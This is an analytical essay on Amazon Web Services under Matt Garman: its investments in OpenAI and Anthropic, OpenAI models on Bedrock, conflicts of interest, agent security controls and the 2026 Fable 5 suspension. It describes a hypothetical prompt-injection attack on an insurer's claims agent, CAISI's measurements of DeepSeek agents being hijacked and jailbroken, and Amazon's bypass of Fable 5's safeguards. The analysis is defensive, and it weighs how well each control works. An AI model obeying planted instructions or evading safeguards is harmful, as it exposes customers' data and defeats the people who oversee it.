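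Critics were already calling deals like this "circular" in November 2025, because OpenAI was losing money and its suppliers were paying for infrastructure in the hope of future returns, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). The criticism applies more to AWS now than it did then, when Amazon had no stake in OpenAI. Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover more than a third of what OpenAI has promised to spend with AWS. The exchange is real, since Amazon gets shares and OpenAI gets computing power. But a sale funded by the supplier is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated customer such as a bank.

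The February agreement also made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. This exclusivity contrasts with Garman's position eight months earlier, when Microsoft was keeping OpenAI's closed models off AWS. He said then, "We encourage all of our partners to be able to be available elsewhere," and that he would love other companies to do the same (Gill, 2025, *AWS Chief Says Amazon Is Expanding Nvidia Chip Access*).

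Amazon has invested less cash in Anthropic than in OpenAI, though it started earlier. It had invested $8 billion by April 2026 and added $10 billion in non-voting shares that quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Amazon (2026) reported that its Anthropic investments produced $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains in the third quarter of 2025, more than it had invested by then.

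### The models reach Bedrock

On 28 April 2026, the day after Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, Garman announced OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock at an event in San Francisco. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reports that Altman appeared by video because he was in court in Oakland for Musk's lawsuit. Garman told Heath that the partnership had been under way for "the last six to nine months", so the companies began work well before they could be sure of selling the models this way. He also predicted that AWS would be "a better partner to OpenAI" than Microsoft.

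The launch included Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. OpenAI (2026) described everything in the launch as a "limited preview", so most customers had to wait. Amazon (2026) has kept a dated log of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI products on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| 28 April | Limited preview of GPT models, Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents |
| 1 June | General release of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex |
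| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| 11 August | Two cybersecurity models, for approved customers |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber, for approved customers |

For *OpenAI’s AWS Push Comes As Customers Embrace Rivals*, Perloff spoke to six firms that were AWS customers or advised them. The firms and their clients were happy with the models already on Bedrock, including Anthropic's and Amazon's cheaper Nova, although some said they might evaluate OpenAI's. The sample is small, and the firms were reacting to an announcement rather than to a product they had tried.

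OpenAI's own account is much more positive. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock. This is probably true in some sense, but OpenAI doesn't give a number or define growth.

Percentage growth would overstate how well OpenAI's closed models are doing on Bedrock, because they started from zero in April. A developer whose usage rises from 1 unit to 20 has grown twentyfold, while one whose usage rises from 100 to 300 has only tripled but has added more than ten times as much. Comparing each developer's first six months on Bedrock would also favor OpenAI, because it arrived when the platform was far bigger. Amazon reported that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

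It also matters whether OpenAI was counting tokens, customers or money. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold in the same year that total tokens rose 17-fold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but a developer could easily lead in tokens and trail in spending, or the reverse.

OpenAI's statement and Amazon's quarterly highlights, which give only totals for Bedrock, don't show whether customers who adopted GPT kept using their old models. That is the most useful missing fact for judging Garman's argument. A company that added GPT and kept Claude for other work is mixing models, as he predicted. If it moved everything from Claude to GPT, it has used its freedom to switch but still runs on one developer's models.

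### Managed agents as a test of choice

Bedrock Managed Agents offers customers less choice than the rest of Bedrock. AgentCore's parts work with any model, whereas Managed Agents comes largely assembled with OpenAI's harness and models. Each agent has its own identity and logs its actions, and the models run on Bedrock. Garman told Stratechery that most customers would want this easier route, and that previously every company had to connect models to its data and tools itself.

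Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI was building the service "exclusively with Amazon", so customers of other clouds could not use it. AWS customers who preferred Claude had no equivalent. Garman left open the possibility of one, saying that "the fullness of time is a long time".

OpenAI's head start was about seven months. On 2 December 2026, AWS announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which combines Anthropic's harness with AWS's security controls, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026). The OpenAI service was still in public preview that week, so OpenAI had little of that head start with a finished product.

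This is a reasonably good result for Garman. AWS didn't reserve its best agent service for OpenAI, even though Amazon had just invested $50 billion in the company. But customers now have to choose between two closed-off services, and though they have a real choice at the start, it gets harder to change later. An insurer that builds its claims agent on OpenAI's version and later prefers Claude would have to move the agent's memory, tools and permissions to a different harness and test everything again.

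AWS offers a way around this. In October it promoted Strands harness, its open-source software for building agents. Amazon says Strands cuts the cost of agent tasks by 32 percent compared with other harnesses running the same frontier models, with equal or better accuracy. In April, Amazon had said that OpenAI's harness would "unlock the full potential" of OpenAI's models. The two claims are in some tension, and Amazon didn't name the other harnesses in its October statement. If Strands did beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's own harnesses, customers would have much less reason to accept an agent service tied to one developer. Independent tests of all three on the same tasks would be more useful than further claims from Amazon.

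### Host, shareholder and competitor

Both managed agent services use models from developers that Amazon partly owns. Mistral or Moonshot could reasonably ask what they would have to do to get a managed agent service for their own models.

AWS hosts Anthropic and OpenAI, Amazon has invested about $68 billion in them, and Amazon's own Nova and Ergo compete with their models. Amazon is also a customer of OpenAI, which agreed in February to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products. Each role gives Amazon a reason to favour some model developers over others.

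Garman replied to this objection at HumanX, promising that AWS gives itself no unfair advantage. According to Digital Today, he saw no problem with backing both companies, because AWS could never have built every service itself and had worked with partners from the start.

The history is accurate, but it addresses only part of the objection. When AWS sold its own database next to a partner's, the worry was that it would favour its own product. Now it also has a financial interest in two of its partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, doing better than the others. Owning part of both gives Amazon less reason to favour one over the other, but it doesn't protect developers in which Amazon has no stake.

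OpenAI and Anthropic have better protection than Garman's promise, because customers can also get their models on Microsoft's cloud. If AWS ran Claude slowly or unreliably, customers could use it on Microsoft's cloud instead. A small developer that depends on Bedrock for most of its sales lacks that protection.

Regulators have reviewed these arrangements but taken little action. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, so it did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change clouds and could give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. Amazon's investments have become much larger since both reviews.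 Newsquawk notes that non-voting shares have historically kept such deals out of formal merger review.

Outsiders can check some of Garman's promise. A testing firm could send identical requests to Claude on Bedrock, on Microsoft's cloud and through Anthropic's own service for several months, then publish the speeds and error rates. It could do the same for GPT. If service were consistently worse on Bedrock while Nova and Ergo were running normally, that would suggest that AWS wasn't keeping the promise. The firm could also record how long each developer's new models take to reach Bedrock, though Microsoft's right to have OpenAI's products first would complicate the comparison.

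The more important evidence is inside AWS, where outsiders can't see how it divides scarce chips among developers, what cut it takes of each developer's sales, or whether its salespeople earn more for selling Nova than Claude. Customers can see that Bedrock matches OpenAI's prices, but not how the two companies split the money. An independent auditor could check all of this with access to the contracts and the records of who got which chips.

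The auditor should also ask what Amazon's model builders can learn from Bedrock. Amazon says neither AWS nor the model developers use customers' prompts or the models' answers for training. But AWS also needs records of how much each customer uses each model for billing. A team deciding what Ergo should do next would find those records very useful, even if it never read a prompt.

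## Security and governance of models that AWS hosts

For most companies that want to use agents, the risk of a disastrous mistake is a more urgent worry than what Amazon can learn from their bills. Garman told Stratechery in April 2026 that customers love what agents could do for them but ask how to avoid "a company-ending event where I screw it up". He called such problems solvable. AWS has spent 20 years building controls for banks, healthcare agencies and governments, and he argued that a cautious company will happily move fast once it knows an agent can act only inside a sandbox.

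In December 2024 Garman told TIME that AI safety needs "belt and suspenders". Developers build safety into a model, and customers add limits that suit their business. An insurer's application shouldn't give healthcare advice, he said, but a healthcare company's may. Letting customers set limits makes sense for off-topic answers, because the insurer knows its business better than AWS does. It works less well for harm to outsiders, such as a model helping someone break into another company's systems, because the customer has less reason to prevent it.

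If something goes wrong with Bedrock Managed Agents, the service AWS built with OpenAI, customers call AWS first, and AWS brings in OpenAI for bugs it can't fix alone. When Stratechery asked whether the agents were ultimately AWS's responsibility, Garman replied, "Yeah, I think that's right," and then described this support process. He didn't say who would pay if an agent leaked a customer database, so companies should settle that in their contracts.

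### One agent and a customer database

Suppose the insurer builds an agent that reads claim letters, looks up policyholders in a database, emails them and pays claims of up to $500. A fraudster sends a letter containing a hidden instruction to email out the whole database. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can mistake data for instructions.

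Bedrock does not share the letters themselves with the model's developer. Garman said that with the OpenAI agents, the whole thing "stays within your VPC". Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, writes in the company's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that a system called Bedrock Mantle also protects developers by guarding their models' weights.

This privacy makes misuse harder to detect, because detecting it requires access to customer data. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study attacks on the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains this requirement but doesn't specify whether it covered prompts sent through Bedrock, so a bank that chose Bedrock for privacy ought to ask.

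The insurer can use the VPC to control which network addresses the agent can reach. The agent's identity and permissions determine which data and tools it can use. AWS can give an agent a role, much as it does for an employee or a program. Altman told Stratechery that nobody has yet worked out whether an agent should log in with its user's account or its own. An agent logged in with a claims manager's account could see everything the manager can, and the logs might not show whether the manager or the agent opened a record.

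AWS advertises that Guardrails block up to 88 percent of harmful content. This figure is a best case, and it is hard to use without knowing which requests AWS tested and how strictly it set the filters. Readers would also need to know how many harmless requests the filters blocked, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

Guardrails also include automated reasoning checks, which compare a model's answer with rules drawn from a company's documents. In *Prove It, Part 3*, a guide for AWS customers, Chunawala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) promise that a team can turn a compliance document into a working check in 30 minutes. The software setup may be that quick, but the insurer's lawyers will probably need longer to agree on what the document means.

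AWS added Greenlight in December 2026. It checks each request the agent makes to use a tool, such as a database or payment system, and blocks requests that break the insurer's rules.

| Control | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts kept from the developer | The developer reading claim letters | Anything the agent itself does |
| VPC | Records going to an unapproved server | Records in an email sent through the approved mail tool |
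| Identity and permissions | The agent opening records outside its own claims | Misuse of records it is allowed to open |
| Guardrails | Hidden instructions and personal data that the filters recognise | Attacks worded in a way the filters miss |
| Greenlight | Emailing a record to anyone but its policyholder, or paying $5,000 | A $400 payment on a forged claim |

The insurer has to configure most of this itself. If it gives the agent a role that can read every record because that is quicker to set up, the permissions control listed in the table won't block anything.

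### What Greenlight can prove

Garman said in his re:Invent keynote that lack of trust keeps customers from putting agents to work, according to *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Companies usually respond by having a person approve each step. That gets harder as agents get faster. Furrier notes that one agent can split an analysis into hundreds or thousands of queries and run them at the same time.

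Greenlight replaces some of those approvals with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out whether a statement follows from a set of rules and facts. A proof covers every case the rules describe, including those a software test would miss because nobody thought of them. AWS has used the method for more than a decade, for example to check whether any combination of settings leaves a customer's stored files open to the internet, where it works well because the question is precise.

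Greenlight begins by denying agents access to every tool and network destination. A language model then drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and past tool calls (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Automated reasoning checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to data the agent shouldn't reach. Before approving a new rule, staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. A gateway outside the agent then enforces the rules, so the agent can't rewrite them. Greenlight is still in preview, and AWS has yet to add support for groups of agents working together.

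AWS's AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent, and Microsoft released a similar toolkit in April. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), thinks Greenlight's advance is that it checks every order in which an agent might call its tools. Reading a customer's record and sending an email are each harmless alone, but doing one after the other can leak data. Greenlight can catch that combination before the agent runs.

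Garman argued for Greenlight by saying that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps leaves "about a 35% success rate". The calculation gives 37 percent (0.999^1000), if errors are independent and a single one ruins the job. But Greenlight stops only the errors that break a written rule. If half of all errors do, and the agent recovers every time Greenlight blocks it, the success rate rises to 61 percent, which is still too low for moving money unattended. The arithmetic is a good reason to limit the damage an agent can do, but Greenlight won't make the agent perform its task well.

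Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That may be true once a rule is in mathematical form, but a language model drafts the rule from ordinary English, and staff can approve a bad draft. Dickson points out that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. He adds that, according to AWS's own documentation, the proofs assume that tools return accurate information, so the agent can go ahead if an identity check wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't cover another spelling.

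Many companies' rules exist only in old folders or in the memories of long-serving staff. Garman acknowledged the difficulty when he told AWS's sales partners that customers "really need your help" (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

Because the rules sit in a gateway, the insurer could replace GPT with Claude and keep the same rules. This makes switching models easier, as Garman wants. Leaving AWS might be harder. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech told CBINEWS that AWS had not published terms for exporting the rules to another company's system.

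### Where a model runs and how it behaves

All these controls work around the model. They can keep a prompt away from DeepSeek, but they don't change how its models behave.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It ran the published weights itself, much as AWS does, so the results are relevant to Bedrock. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AWS was selling the other two DeepSeek models, the original R1 and V3.1.

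The twelvefold gap in hijacking rates is too large to attribute to bias, even though CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to do well. CAISI's results don't cover DeepSeek's later models. The insurer's controls would have to stop about 92 percent of hijackings to make an agent running R1-0528 as safe as one running an American model with no controls.

Closed models come with some protection outside the weights. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 is safer for general use because Anthropic added stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Downloaded weights don't include these safeguards, so customers using R1 have to add their own, with Guardrails or another tool. That work should count against the lower price of an open-weight model.

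Model routing makes the choice harder. If the cheaper models that AWS's smart router picks are also easier to hijack, the customer saves money but loses some security. A customer trying the router in shadow mode should check how easily those models can be hijacked, as well as what they cost.

Choosing a model is partly a safety decision, and AWS could help customers more with it. Bedrock has tools for evaluating models on a customer's own prompts, but few insurers have staff who know how to test whether an agent can be hijacked. AWS could run tests like CAISI's on every model it sells and publish the results next to the prices. Amazon has people who can do this work, since they found a weakness in Fable 5 within days of its release.

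### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, but gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Jassy was among the technology leaders who then took concerns about the models to senior US officials. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

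On Friday 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, speaking for the administration, wrote that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and that "Dario refused". Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). She had read the report, though she got it from Anthropic.

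The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it's hard to see why the old ones justified an emergency order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it remained unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concern about foreign users. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome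 "a fragile truce".

Fable 5 disappeared from every cloud, so having accounts with several providers would not have helped. Access to several models helped because Bedrock customers could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had reached general release on Bedrock only eleven days before the order.

Amazon may simply have acted as a responsible host. It tested a powerful model it was selling, found a weakness and told people who could act. It also had a lot to lose, as a shareholder in Anthropic and a seller of Claude. Herzog wrote that when AWS releases models, it considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to customers.

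Tech Times sees a conflict of interest instead, because Amazon finances Anthropic, hosts its models and competes with them through Nova. Anthropic's test results add to the suspicion because they showed that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which AWS kept selling, could find the same flaws. But Anthropic published those results afterwards, and Amazon may not have known about them at the time.

Sabotage seems unlikely, because Amazon could gain little for Nova from a few weeks without Fable 5, and its stake in Anthropic was worth billions. But Amazon's power over its suppliers is a problem even if its motives were good. A small developer on Bedrock now has to consider that its host tests its models and can take the results to the Treasury secretary. Security researchers normally tell a product's maker first and allow time for a fix, often 90 days. Only three days passed between Fable 5's release and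 the order, so Anthropic can't have had long to make a fix, whenever Amazon told it.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a weakness on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on new capability, because weaker models could do the same. The scale would be more useful with a rule that a host must tell the developer before telling the government, except in an emergency.

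### Garman on regulation

Garman seems to have said nothing in public about Jassy's warning. Tech Times cites only his remarks at HumanX two months earlier, about investing in partners and competing with them. Herzog didn't mention the warning either when she announced Fable 5's return to Bedrock.

Garman has been clearer about what he wants from government for AWS itself. When TIME asked about the incoming Trump administration in December 2024, he said he hoped it would loosen restrictions on building data centres and cut "bureaucratic red tape" so that the US could keep its lead over China. He also said that AI was becoming as important to national defence as guns. He didn't mention rules for AI models in his answer.

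When Garman talks about rules for AI, he usually means the ones customers write for their own agents. He doesn't appear to have said whether governments should test models before release or have the power to withdraw them. Anthropic has taken a position on this, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Garman has a practical reason to take a position, because a government order can remove any of the roughly 100 models AWS sells. In June, companies whose agents ran on Fable 5 lost access to it without warning on a Friday evening. A law that gave cloud customers a few days to switch models, except in real emergencies, would fit his argument for choice well.
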